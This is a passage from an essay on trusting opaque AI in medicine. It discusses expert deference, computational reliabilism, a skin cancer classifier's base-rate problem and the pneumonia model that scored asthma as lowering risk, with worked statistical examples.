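where *x*₁ is the value of the first pixel, and so on. No ordinary belief about dogs corresponds to this quantity. One could say that the answer would have changed if the second pixel had been blue, and for this picture that might be true. But it wouldn't help anyone predict the answer for the next picture, and Dennett requires an intentional explanation to make behaviour predictable. An approximate explanation from a second program doesn't solve the problem, since nobody can check whether it matches a quantity that nobody understands.

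This is a good objection to the claim that AI can always give human-style reasons. Günther and Kasirzadeh's solution is less convincing. They say we must rely on design explanations for such networks, but in this example the design explanation of the quantity is the formula, and a patient or a judge can do very little with that.

Their double standard is also only a default. They say people should make decisions as transparent as they can when the sacrifice is reasonable, and they accept that losing a powerful but opaque system could override this. In Hinton's question, choosing the human surgeon means ten fewer cures in every hundred patients, so someone could accept their whole first argument and still choose the AI surgeon.

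### The patient already defers

Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, compares AI with specialists, whose reasoning is a black box to nearly everyone else. She thinks both sides are wrong to compare it with ordinary people, who can usually explain themselves to one another. A surgeon can simplify her reasons for a patient, but he would need something like her training to follow them fully. He is still right to rely on her, and his trust rests on the examining boards and licensing bodies that certify surgeons and can take away their licences.

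Ross asks whether similar institutions could certify opaque AI. She doesn't think that every accurate system deserves deference. She adapts her conditions from the philosopher John Hardwig's account of when a layperson should rely on an expert:

1. Neither humans nor transparent models have done the task on the scale planned for the AI.
2. Transparent models can't in practice do it.
3. Nobody can satisfactorily explain the opaque model in the time available, given how urgent the task is.

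She adds that the benefits must outweigh both the harm from failure and the harm from not doing the task. She says many existing uses of opaque AI may not meet the first condition.

Hinton's surgeon does not clearly meet these conditions. If the machine only replaces human surgeons who already treat everyone with this cancer, it fails the first condition, whatever its cure rate. But Ross also asks whether a transparent process, human or artificial, could do the task equally well, and a human surgeon with an 80% cure rate does not do it as well as the machine. The cure rate seems a better reason to use the machine than how many operations it performs, so the first condition may be too strict.

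The comparison with experts is also incomplete, because another surgeon can follow much of the reasoning that is opaque to a surgeon's patient, and the boards that certify surgeons consist largely of other surgeons. Crooked Timber's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026), a blog post, treats opacity as often a practical matter of how much effort it would take to follow a process in the time available. By that measure, a colleague may need only an hour to understand why a surgeon operated, whereas a century spent studying a neural network's weights might not be enough to find its reasons.

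Ross recognizes that certifying AI will be harder. Licensing bodies earned their reputation over a long history, which AI doesn't have. She suggests we might count training epochs instead of years. But an epoch is one pass through the training data, and going over the same records again is a poor substitute for seeing new patients.

Her better suggestion is to build several models with different designs, train them on different data, and see whether they agree. Suppose two models each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time, so when they agree they are right in 81 cases out of 82, or about 99%. If they make exactly the same errors, they always agree and are still right only 90% of the time. Agreement is therefore useful only if the models' errors are independent, and two models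 trained on records from similar hospitals may have learned the same mistakes.

### Ninety per cent of which patients?

Hinton's question doesn't say who the 90% were. Suppose, with figures invented for this example, that the machine's trial included almost nobody who had already had surgery in the same part of the body, and that it cures only 55% of such patients. At a hospital where they make up 30% of the total, the machine's overall cure rate is

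0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 55% = 79.5%

This is slightly below the human surgeon's 80%, assuming she does equally well with both groups. The two surgeons would have the same success rate at a hospital where about 29% of patients had had earlier surgery.

A hospital that looked only at the overall rates might miss how much the choice of surgeon matters. Out of 1,000 patients, the machine alone would cure 795 and the human alone 800. If the machine operated on the 700 patients without earlier surgery and the human on the other 300, they would cure 630 and 240, or 870 in all.

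An explanation of a single operation probably wouldn't reveal the problem. The stated reason for a cut might be the position of the tumour and nearby blood vessels, which would sound equally sensible for either group. A more general explanation could help. If engineers found that the machine locates an organ by an edge that scar tissue tends to blur, any surgeon would worry about patients with scars, but she still wouldn't know whether the machine cured 55% of them or 85%.

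Testing by subgroup would supply that number, and a gap this large is easy to detect. Among 20 patients with earlier surgery, the machine would cure about 11, while a 90% cure rate would mean about 18. If the true rate were 90%, the chance of 11 or fewer cures would be less than one in 10,000. Smaller gaps take far more patients to detect. A trial would need roughly 700 patients in each group to have a good chance of distinguishing 90% from 85%.

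The harder part is knowing which groups to compare. Hospitals routinely record age and sex, but a trial's organizers might not think to ask about earlier operations. They also can't simply test every characteristic, because if they checked 20 irrelevant ones at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, they should expect one false alarm. With the discovery about scar tissue, they would know where to look. They might also learn this from a nurse who had noticed that the machine's unsuccessful operations tended to be on patients with old scars.

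The human surgeon's 80% average could also include a group of patients with much worse results, and that group would be harder to find. If she does 100 of these operations a year, about 30 will be on patients who have had earlier surgery, and her skills may change while the evidence builds up. Fifty identical machines working at the same rate would operate on 1,500 such patients in a year. That favours Hinton, who did ask for experiments to check for bias. But all fifty machines would also have the same weakness. Until someone compared the groups, a patient with earlier surgery who chose the machine for its 90% average would be giving up a four-in-five chance of a cure for one only slightly better than even.

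## A skin cancer classifier: whether a good track record is enough

A dermatologist photographs a dark patch on a patient's arm, and a program sorts the picture into one of five classes. Three are cancers (melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma and basal cell carcinoma) and two are usually harmless (ordinary moles and warty growths called seborrheic keratoses). The program is a black box, but Durán and Jongsma use a classifier of this kind to argue that the dermatologist can still be justified in believing the result.

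Holm (2023) names the two positions in this dispute. On the Validation View, a doctor may use an opaque result if someone has validated the system by established standards of safety and reliability. On the Explanation View, which Holm defends, the doctor must also have access to an explanation of why the system produced that result. Durán and Jongsma are close to the Validation View about what a doctor may believe, but not about what she may do. They first argue that the available explanations wouldn't help her.

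### Adding an interpreter

Call the classifier A. Someone who wants to make A transparent adds a second program, P, which reports how A's results depend on the size, shape and colour of the lesion. The argument against P goes as follows:

1. The dermatologist cannot follow A herself.
2. P gives her an account of A, typically a heat map or a decision tree.
3. That account justifies a belief about A only if she has reason to think it correct.
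4. P is also an algorithm. It may ignore variables that mattered or group cases in a biased way, and she can't tell this from the picture it produces.
5. To trust P she would need an account of P, which would have to come from somewhere she also trusts.

So the same question now applies to P instead of A, and nobody has answered it. Durán and Jongsma (2021) call this the "algorithm regress" in *Response to our reviewers*.

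The argument depends on a gap between a model and the account of it, and a model that is interpretable from the start has no such gap. Rudin's list of arrest rules, for example, is itself the predictor, and anyone can apply it by hand. The search that found those rules is harder to follow, but nobody has to follow the search to read the rules. (They would still need testing, of course, because a rule can be perfectly clear and predict badly.)

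Durán and Jongsma's only objection to interpretable models is a brief and separate one, that building them may defeat the purpose of using AI. That depends on how much accuracy is lost, and the regress argument has no bearing on that loss. Rudin's best evidence concerns tables of facts rather than photographs, so a hospital may not be able to buy an interpretable skin classifier as accurate as a black-box one. If it buys the black-box one and adds an interpreter, the regress argument applies to that interpreter.

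Even there, the regress argument proves less than it seems to. Suppose the heat map shows that A relied on the ragged edge of a lesion. A developer can blur that edge in the photograph, run A again and see whether the melanoma score drops. If it drops for 480 lesions out of 500, she has decent evidence that the maps are right, without needing a third program. The test isn't perfect, since a blurred photograph may be unlike anything A was trained on. But Durán and Jongsma can hardly reject this kind of evidence, because they rely on it to justify trust in A. If outside testing can justify trust in a classifier that nobody can follow, it can do the same for an interpreter. The regress is a problem only for someone who thinks that seeing inside a program is the only acceptable reason to trust it.

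### Reliable machines and lucky ones

Their alternative adapts reliabilism, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory of justification. On this view, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs, whether or not the believer can say how the process works. If you see a cup on the table, you are justified in believing that it's there because eyesight in good light is usually right, even though you couldn't describe what your visual system did. A belief taken from a horoscope isn't justified, even if it turns out to be true, because horoscopes aren't usually right.

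Durán and Nico Formanek first developed a version of reliabilism for computer simulations, which they called computational reliabilism. *Grounds for trust* (2019) illustrates it with an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made you a good cup this morning, tomorrow's will probably be good too, but you have much less reason to expect that if an unreliable machine made this morning's cup by luck. Durán and Jongsma apply the same reasoning to an imaginary program, dose-AI, which calculates chemotherapy doses. In their view, the staff are justified in trusting a dose because dose-AI is reliable, and they don't need to retrace the calculation.

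Someone still has to check whether a program is reliable or has just been lucky. Durán and Jongsma take four "reliability indicators" from the earlier work, and all four apply to the skin classifier.

One indicator is verification and validation. Developers verify a program by comparing its answers with known solutions, which can expose errors in the code, and they validate it on real cases, such as lesions with biopsy results. Another indicator is robustness analysis, which tests whether a result reflects something real or is a by-product of how the developers built the model. Checking whether models of different designs agree, as Ross proposes, is one way to do this.

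A third indicator is the history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, meaning what engineers have learned from earlier programs. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, gives the example of Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients overdoses. Its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup mechanism to prevent a disaster if the software failed. If a skin classifier had the same shortcomings, hospitals would have a reason to distrust it before looking at its results.

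The fourth is expert knowledge, meaning the judgement of the people who build, supervise and use the program. It matters partly because a program can be reliable in one place and not another. Durán reports that Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that recommended cancer treatments, did well in the United States, but that in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched what local clinicians thought best. A hospital in Copenhagen therefore could not rely only on the program's record in New York. The mismatch does not prove that the program was wrong, though, since the local doctors could have been.

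These indicators came from work on simulations, and Durán and Jongsma said they would need to be adjusted and added to for medical AI. One of their commentators, Grote, raised uncertainty quantification, which means having the system report how unsure it is about each result. Durán and Jongsma replied that they could add this because they had never meant the list to be complete or ranked. That makes the theory flexible but gives a hospital little help when the indicators conflict. If a classifier agrees with the biopsies but changes its answer when someone rotates the photograph, the theory has no rule for how much the second finding should count against the first. In 2025, Durán still listed such conflicts among the unsolved problems.

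### An accurate classifier that nobody should believe

In the same restatement, Durán groups the indicators into technical performance, fit with scientific knowledge and practice, and scrutiny by scientific and other communities. He also writes that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record" but depends on the algorithm's propensity, meaning how it would usually perform over an appropriate range of cases, including new ones.

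Durán supports this with a network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. Of the more than 1,850 identity photographs they used, about 1,120 showed people with no convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network scored 0.954 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Durán reads this as getting about 95% of faces right, but the scale measures how often the network gives a randomly chosen "criminal" face a higher score than a randomly chosen "non-criminal" one. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests the original had picked up some real difference between the two sets of photographs.

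Durán denies that this justifies believing that a particular person is a criminal. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network has no connection with what psychologists and social scientists know about crime. He calls such work "just a bunch of data analysis".

He also thinks that transparency would not have helped, because the functions that produce an output can't justify it. But transparency can still undermine a belief that it can't justify. People could reject the network without any argument about the nature of crime if they found that it was responding to shirt collars, much as the X-ray network had responded to the word "portable".

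The skin classifier also learned from photographs and labels, with no medical theory built in, so Durán's complaint might apply to it too, but its labels are much better. A pathologist can confirm a melanoma under a microscope, whereas the label "criminal" records what police and courts have done. Durán also accepts that researchers can come to trust an algorithm with no science built in once they have checked its results against a larger body of knowledge and run clinical trials. Scrutiny matters even for a program with a good scientific basis. When a search program called BenevolentAI identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19, other researchers warned that the drug might weaken the body's defences against other viruses. The team accepted that this limited which patients should have it, and later laboratory tests supported their suggestion.

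However, the appeal to propensity creates a difficulty, because a record of past results doesn't show what a classifier would do with images from an unfamiliar camera, just as a record of safe crossings doesn't show whether a bridge will hold a heavier lorry. Durán says people trust microscopes partly because their makers used the laws of optics to build them, but nobody has comparable knowledge of a large neural network.

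In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, a newer statement of the theory, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) partly concede this point. They are answering the philosopher Ramón Alvarado, who stresses the importance of a system's internal properties and the difficulty of diagnosing failures from outside. They say that access to the inside can contribute to the case for reliability but is often optional. They expect monitoring, rules for escalating difficult cases and control over updates to make failures detectable. Monitoring can reveal that errors have increased, but it is less good at revealing why, which was Alvarado's concern.

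### Right 90% of the time and usually wrong about cancer

Durán defines a reliable algorithm as one that produces true outputs most of the time. Reduce the skin classifier to two outputs, "malignant" and "benign", and give it the eye program's figures: 90% for both sensitivity and specificity, in a general practice where 2% of the lesions are malignant. As in the eye clinic, most of its alarms are then false. The share of "malignant" outputs that are true is

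(0.90 × 0.02) / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98) = 0.018 / 0.116 ≈ 15.5%

This is a problem for the definition. The classifier is right about 900 lesions in every 1,000, so it produces true outputs most of the time, but its "malignant" outputs are wrong more than five times out of six. Its "benign" outputs are true 99.8% of the time, but 98% of the lesions are benign anyway. A program that printed "benign" for every photograph would be right more often than the classifier and would never detect a cancer.

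Suppose a specialist clinic buys the program, and 30% of the lesions there are malignant because general practitioners have already ruled out many harmless ones. With the same sensitivity and specificity, about 79% of "malignant" outputs are correct. But 4.5% of "benign" outputs are wrong, compared with 0.2% in the general practice, so a "benign" output should reassure a patient much less at the clinic.

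Critics of reliabilism call this difficulty the generality problem. We can describe the process behind any belief broadly or narrowly, and the broad process may be reliable when the narrow one isn't. The dermatologist's belief came from "the classifier", but also from "the classifier's malignant outputs in general practice". Ferrario and colleagues partly address this problem by tying reliability to a given task and context. They want developers to report performance for relevant subgroups, and to choose a balance between sensitivity and specificity that fits the standards of the field. But "sorting skin lesions in general practice" is still too broad a task, because it includes one output that is nearly always true and another that is usually false. A usable claim would need to be narrower, such as "reliable for ruling out melanoma in patients who come to their general practitioner".

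A reliabilist could instead say that the dermatologist is justified in believing that the chance of malignancy has risen from 2% to about 15%, but not that the lesion is malignant. Even this weaker belief is justified only if the figures for sensitivity and specificity hold for patients like hers.

### From believing to acting

A 15% chance of cancer can be quite enough to act on. Let *p* be the chance that a lesion is malignant, *H* the harm of leaving a cancer in place and *h* the harm of a needless biopsy. Taking the biopsy does less expected harm than leaving the lesion alone when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *h*, which is to say when

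*p* > *h* / (*H* + *h*)

If missing a cancer is 20 times as bad as a needless biopsy, the threshold for a biopsy is a 1/21 chance of cancer, or just under 5%. The dermatologist should therefore take a biopsy after a "malignant" output even though she ought to think the output is probably false, so she can be justified in acting on a result that she isn't justified in believing.

Durán and Jongsma emphasize the opposite case, in which a doctor is justified in believing a result but still doesn't know what to do. They imagine an algorithm that detects a raised risk of late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both groups think they are putting safety first. They accept the same *p* in the formula but disagree about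 the two harms, and evidence about the algorithm can't settle that disagreement. Durán and Jongsma conclude that justified belief is necessary for acting on a result but not sufficient, and that doctors have to deliberate about what to do, usually with the patient. The biopsy example suggests that justified belief isn't even necessary, unless the belief in question is about a probability.

In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) accept the distinction between believing and acting but doubt that the two are so separate in medicine. A diagnostic algorithm may already contain a judgement about what counts as a healthy body. An algorithm that recommends chemotherapy may reflect some view of how much pain a longer life is worth, and if it is a black box, neither doctor nor patient can find out what that view is.

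The cut-off score above which the skin classifier labels a lesion malignant also reflects a judgement like this. A company that lowers the cut-off will catch more cancers but cause more needless biopsies. It can publish the cut-off and its reasons without anyone examining the network's inner workings, so opacity is not much of an obstacle here. The chemotherapy program is a harder case because, if it learned from the past choices of thousands of doctors, it may have absorbed a trade-off between pain and survival that nobody wrote down. Durán and Jongsma suggest that such systems should rank several suitable treatments and give information about their risks and side effects, so that the patient can choose by her own values. That would help, though the ranking would also depend on some trade-off.

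Véliz and colleagues also object that a reliable system can become unreliable. In their example, a toxic factory causes severe cancers in one postal district, and a black box learns to diagnose a serious cancer whenever a scan from that district is doubtful. Five years after the factory closes, the black box is still making these diagnoses, and some patients have tumours removed that would never have harmed them. Nobody notices, because no one can observe what a tumour would have done after a surgeon has removed it. Véliz and colleagues claim that only randomized trials would expose this, and that the indicators of computational reliabilism would not. This is a little unfair to the theory, since its indicators could include randomized trials. But someone who knew that the program used the postal district could have predicted the problem when the factory closed, without a trial.

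They also caught an apparent contradiction. Durán and Jongsma argue that computational reliabilism does not require transparency, but in the same article they also call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that a black box is reliable. If transparency were necessary, no true black box could be shown to be reliable. The published response describes computational reliabilism as an alternative to transparency that doesn't require looking inside the algorithm, but it doesn't explain why the article called transparency necessary. That statement is best read as a slip, because later versions of the theory don't require transparency.

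According to the response, doctors should at least be able to judge whether an output is reasonable for the diagnostic procedure, and to understand the input data and their quality. They also need to notice when their skills are declining, but they don't need to be programmers.

### A forecast the doctor cannot check

Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) argue in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* that a doctor can meet all these requirements and still lack knowledge. In their example, an opaque AI system predicts the risk that a patient's breast cancer will return. Her doctor has evidence that the system is reliable, but systems sometimes malfunction, and he can't see how this one reached its result or check whether the result is correct. A great deal also depends on it. In their view, he is lucky if he forms a true belief under these conditions, and knowledge is incompatible with luck.

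A stopped clock is the usual illustration of that last idea. If you glance at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago, you will form a true belief about the time, but you won't know the time, because you would have been wrong a minute earlier. Many philosophers conclude that knowledge must be safe, meaning that the belief could not easily have been false. Schmidt and colleagues apply their own version, Safety*, relative to the doctor's perspective. As far as he can tell, today's forecast could easily be one of the bad ones.

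A reliabilist will reject the appeal to the doctor's perspective. If the system is working normally, the doctor's belief comes from a process that is usually right, and his inability to confirm this today is no more damaging than your inability to inspect your own visual system. He can't check a blood test himself either, and laboratories occasionally mix up samples. If Schmidt and colleagues are right about the forecast, it may follow that doctors rarely know the results of blood tests. But when a blood result looks odd, the laboratory can rerun the sample or trace the mix-up, whereas rerunning the network will just produce the same number.

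The two sides may disagree less than they appear to. Durán and Jongsma claim that doctors can have justified beliefs, Schmidt and colleagues deny that doctors have knowledge, and both claims can be true. If you hold one of a million lottery tickets, you are justified in believing that it will lose, but many philosophers would say that you don't know it will. Doctors make good decisions based on such beliefs every day. So the loss of knowledge might matter less for treatment than Schmidt and colleagues' title suggests, as long as the probability is sound.

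In practice, it is hard to check whether the system's forecasts are sound. Suppose it gives a patient a 12% risk of recurrence. Whether or not her cancer returns, that one outcome can't show whether the forecast was right. The hospital can check the forecasts only across a group. If they are accurate, about 120 of every 1,000 patients given a 12% risk should have a recurrence, and counting them may take years. The skin classifier's "malignant" outputs are easier to check, because a biopsy will show whether the lesion is cancerous. Its "benign" outputs are harder to check, because those lesions are usually left in place without a biopsy.

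Checking groups also won't protect an individual from a malfunction. Suppose a nurse enters a tumour's size in centimetres when the system expects millimetres. The system treats a 20-millimetre tumour as a 2-millimetre one and produces a reassuringly low risk. Its excellent record with other patients doesn't help this one. A doctor who could see the inputs would probably spot the mistake without knowing how the network works. Seeing the inputs falls well short of having an explanation, but it gives her information about this patient's result that a track record can't.

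### The dermatologist and the program together

Ferrario and colleagues also change the theory to assess the doctor and the program as a pair, because a patient usually relies on a doctor who has consulted a program. The patient is justified in believing the pair's result if the way the two work together is reliable. Their example is again a dermatologist, who reviews the lesions on which she and the program disagree, asks colleagues when its result conflicts with what she knows, and takes courses on its weaknesses. Her clinic regularly compares the performance of the program alone, the dermatologists alone, and the two together.

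Clinics have to measure separately how well a doctor and the classifier perform together, because they can't assume that the pair will do better than either alone. Ferrario and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of more than 100 studies, in which people assisted by AI often outperformed people alone but on average did not outperform whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

The rule for combining their judgements matters a great deal. Suppose the dermatologist alone has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, the program has 90% for both as before, and their errors are independent (which is optimistic). Among 1,000 lesions, 20 are malignant. If she biopsies only the lesions that both flag as suspicious, she will find 72% of the cancers, or about 14 of the 20, with 24 biopsies. If she biopsies every lesion that either flags, she will find 98% of them, but with 206 biopsies.

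One solution, which *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) draws from Durán and Jongsma, is to let whichever is more reliable decide when the program and the dermatologist disagree. The paper concludes that computational reliabilism can't yet deliver this, because comparisons at different levels can favour different sides. The generality problem arises here too, since the program may do better than dermatologists in general but worse than this dermatologist, or better on lesions in general but worse on those under a fingernail.

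The kind of mistake also matters. The philosopher Paul Humphreys has argued that some errors are so egregious that they should affect our view of an algorithm's reliability however rarely they occur. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) defends reliabilism against him. Suppose two classifiers each miss 2 melanomas out of 20. The first misses small early lesions that experts would argue about, and the second misses large bleeding ones that any doctor would recognize. Humphreys has a point that the second classifier's errors are more alarming, since they suggest that it isn't responding to the signs of the disease at all. But a dermatologist who examines every patient herself would catch those errors and might well miss small early melanomas. Her patients could be safer with the second classifier, while someone checking a mole at home with a phone would be safer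 with the first.

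## A pneumonia model that scored asthma as lowering risk

In the mid-1990s, researchers on a large project about the cost of health care trained several kinds of program to predict which pneumonia patients would die. They hoped hospitals could use the predictions to admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home with antibiotics. Neural networks predicted deaths most accurately, but the researchers judged them too risky to try on patients and chose a simpler method.

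Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain why in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. Another program in the project produced rules that people could read, one of which gave patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of dying from pneumonia than other patients. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule matched the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatic patients the intensive care that had lowered their death rate.

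The rule came from the readable program, though London and others tell the story about the neural network. Caruana and colleagues inferred that the networks had learned the same pattern from the same data. They could have fixed a network's error about asthma, for instance by retraining it without asthmatic patients, but they were more worried about errors they hadn't found. If pregnant women also received especially aggressive treatment, a network might have recommended sending them home too.

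So the project went ahead with logistic regression, which gives each factor a single weight and adds up the results. This model also scored asthma as lowering risk, but the researchers could correct that by changing one number. The networks were never used to decide anyone's treatment, so the example shows a danger that researchers foresaw rather than actual harm to patients.

### One graph for each factor

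Caruana and colleagues later went back to one of the project's datasets with a newer method. The dataset covers 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (about 11%) died, and includes 46 facts about each patient, such as age, temperature and blood test results. The researchers trained their models on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

The newer method produces a generalized additive model, which scores each factor separately and adds up the scores:

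log odds of death = baseline + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(asthma) + *f*₃(temperature) + …

The log odds are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of death. Logistic regression requires every *f* to be a straight line, but an additive model allows any shape, so it can show that age makes little difference up to 50 and a great deal between 66 and 90. Anyone can look at an *f* as a graph of the score against the factor. Caruana and colleagues also included scores for ten pairs of factors, such as age combined with cancer, which brought the model to 56 terms.

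A patient with a 10% risk has log odds of about −2.2. Suppose the asthma graph gives her a score of −0.3 (an invented figure). Her log odds fall to −2.5 and her predicted risk to 7.6%. A doctor who notices the negative score can delete the graph, which returns her risk to 10%, or redraw it to give +0.3, which raises her risk to 13%. The method centres every graph on an average score of zero, so deleting one doesn't raise or lower predictions overall. Nobody could make the same edit to a neural network, because asthma affects its output through weights that also carry the effects of other factors.

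Caruana advises developers to keep a suspect factor in the model during training. If they deleted the asthma column first, the method could assign part of asthma's effect to related factors such as wheezing, where a doctor would be less likely to recognize it. With asthma included, most of the effect should appear in one graph, which the doctor can then remove.

Deciding what to draw instead is harder. If hospitals sent nearly all asthmatic patients to intensive care, the records contain almost no evidence of how dangerous pneumonia is for an asthmatic at home, so the doctor has to supply a number from her own knowledge. The test data can't confirm that number, because asthmatic patients in the test set had the same intensive care as those in the training set. The corrected model would probably look less accurate than the uncorrected one.

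The graphs also showed patterns the earlier project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, but they want this investigated further before anyone edits the graphs. The heart-rate graph was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, a range in which no patient had a recorded rate. Whoever compiled the data had apparently entered every normal heart rate as zero. If a hospital had entered a patient's true rate of 80, the model's score for that rate would not have been based on any patient data.

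### A correct answer to another question

London thinks the asthma case shows the need for better validation, not for interpretable models. In his view the prediction was correct, because asthmatic patients who received the usual aggressive care were less likely to die. The error would have been using the prediction to decide who needed that care. The model might still help a hospital find patients who are likely to die despite standard treatment and might benefit from more.

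Caruana largely agrees with London about what was wrong. He says the unedited model would be good for a health insurer, which wants to know what will happen to patients under normal care, but that it needs repair before a hospital uses it for admissions. He and London disagree about whether people need to see inside the model to protect patients from it.

London also points out that treatment affected every patient's chance of survival, not just that of asthmatic patients, which counts against relying on edits. A doctor notices the asthma graph because it shows asthma lowering risk. But suppose cancer would triple the odds of death in untreated patients, and good care reduced this to a doubling. The cancer graph would still show a higher risk, so it would look sensible and nobody would correct it. A model could therefore keep many errors after a doctor had fixed everything that looked odd.

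London also suggests that even a simple system would have learned how dangerous asthma is if the data had included each patient's treatment. That would work only if a fair number of asthmatic patients had gone without intensive care. If hospitals never sent asthmatic patients home, even detailed treatment records couldn't show what would have happened to them there.

### Whether a test would have found the problem

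The usual test on held-out records would not have revealed the problem with the asthma rule, because the asthmatic patients in those records had also received intensive care. The model gives them a low risk, few of them die, and the prediction looks right. Testing asthmatic patients separately would give the same result, as would testing on records from another hospital that also treated them aggressively. This makes the asthma rule harder to detect than the X-ray network's reliance on the word "portable", which new equipment could have exposed.

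A prospective trial, which London requires before clinical use, could reveal the problem because doctors would act on the predictions, but the result might not be clear. Imagine a trial with 2,000 patients under usual care and 2,000 whose admission depends on the model, with 100 asthmatic patients in each group. Under usual care, 5 of the 100 die. In the other group, doctors follow the model and send 60 of the 100 home, where 15% of them die, and 5% of the remaining 40 die in hospital. That makes 11 deaths instead of 5, so about six patients would have died because of the model. With about 200 deaths in each group overall, six more would be impossible to distinguish from chance. Even among the asthmatic patients alone, a gap that size would occur more than one time in ten if the model made no difference.

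A much easier test works on a black box. Researchers could have switched the asthma entry from "no" to "yes" for every patient in the test set and run the network again. Repeating this for all 46 factors would be quick even on an old computer. A lung specialist who read the list of changes in predicted risk would probably have questioned the result for asthma, and perhaps those for chest pain and chronic lung disease.

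The philosopher Maya Krishnan makes this point more generally in *Against Interpretability* (2020), arguing that people who call for interpretability can often achieve their goals by other means. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) counts Krishnan among the pragmatists, who regard opacity as a problem when it obstructs some purpose. Here the purpose was to find dangerous patterns before using the model on patients, and changing one entry at a time would do that fairly well.

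Checking the average effect of asthma on a neural network's predictions could miss the problem. Asthma might lower the predicted risk of older patients and raise that of younger ones, so that the average change looked harmless. Checking every pair of factors would take 1,035 comparisons, and every set of three another 15,180. In the additive model, a reviewer would only need to check the asthma graph and any pairs that include asthma. Still, the case doesn't show that only an interpretable model could have exposed the rule.

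It is less clear who would have thought to look. A doctor asked which pneumonia patients hospitals already treated with special care might well have named asthmatics. Someone could also have compared deaths among patients with and without asthma before training a model, but could easily have explained the difference away by assuming the asthmatics were younger. But the earlier project, which included doctors, hadn't recognized the patterns for chest pain and lung disease. Caruana and colleagues found them by going through the graphs without knowing what they were looking for. I think this is the best evidence in the case for understanding a model, whether from its form or by systematically changing its inputs, because an accuracy test wouldn't have prompted anyone to look for these patterns.

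Grote also says transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work in new settings. Larger and more varied data, for example, may achieve this without transparency, although he doubts that data will be enough by itself in medicine, where privacy rules limit the sharing of records. More data would do little to correct the asthma error, since a million records from hospitals that all sent asthmatic patients to intensive care would contain the same misleading pattern.

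### What an interpretable model costs in accuracy

London's warning about a "lethal prejudice" applies only when the simpler model is less accurate and nobody has shown that patients gain something in return. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least as a general rule. Her proposed ban on black boxes would apply only where an interpretable model performs equally well, so someone could accept both the ban and London's warning.

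In the 1990s it did. On one of the project's pneumonia datasets, the neural network scored 0.86 on the scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and logistic regression scored 0.77. On the dataset that Caruana and colleagues used again, the gap was only about 0.02. They compared five newer or standard methods on it, and on a much larger set of records used to predict which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days:

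| Method | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest (black box) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (black box) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The two black boxes each combine many decision trees. On the pneumonia data, the better additive model would get only about eight more right than LogitBoost in 1,000 comparisons between a patient who died and one who survived. The comparison includes no neural network, but *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the summary of a talk on the same work, reports that the additive model matched the best networks from the 1990s. London describes Caruana and colleagues as preferring a less accurate model. That fits the original project's choice of logistic regression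 better than it fits the additive model.

The readmission model was almost exactly as accurate as LogitBoost, but it is much harder to call interpretable because it has 4,456 terms, more than any doctor will read. Caruana and colleagues suggest showing the doctor the terms that matter most for each patient, starting with those that raise the risk most. This helps explain why a patient is at high risk, but a factor that wrongly lowers the risk, as asthma did, would be at the bottom of the list.

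Rudin reports that interpretable models did as well as black boxes in a 2018 competition to predict which borrowers would default. The credit-scoring company FICO ran the competition, and the organizers had asked for black boxes with explanations added afterwards. An additive model that Rudin had helped to build won a prize. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the methods differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Her team gained much more by reading the models, finding mistakes in the data and starting again. This process can catch mistakes like the heart rates entered as zero.

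Rudin also argues that accurate interpretable models should be common. Many quite different models often fit a limited amount of data about equally well, so the set of models nearly as accurate as the best one is large. The larger this "Rashomon set" (named after the film in which witnesses give different accounts of one event), the more likely it is to include a simple model. She presents this as a reason to expect such models, not as a proof, and admits that they can be hard to find.

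But a large Rashomon set also makes each interpretable model less informative. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) points out that the graphs of additive models with similar accuracy can show considerably different patterns. One model might give asthma a clearly negative score, and another might assign much of the effect to lung disease. A doctor who saw only the second could read it correctly and still overlook the problem.

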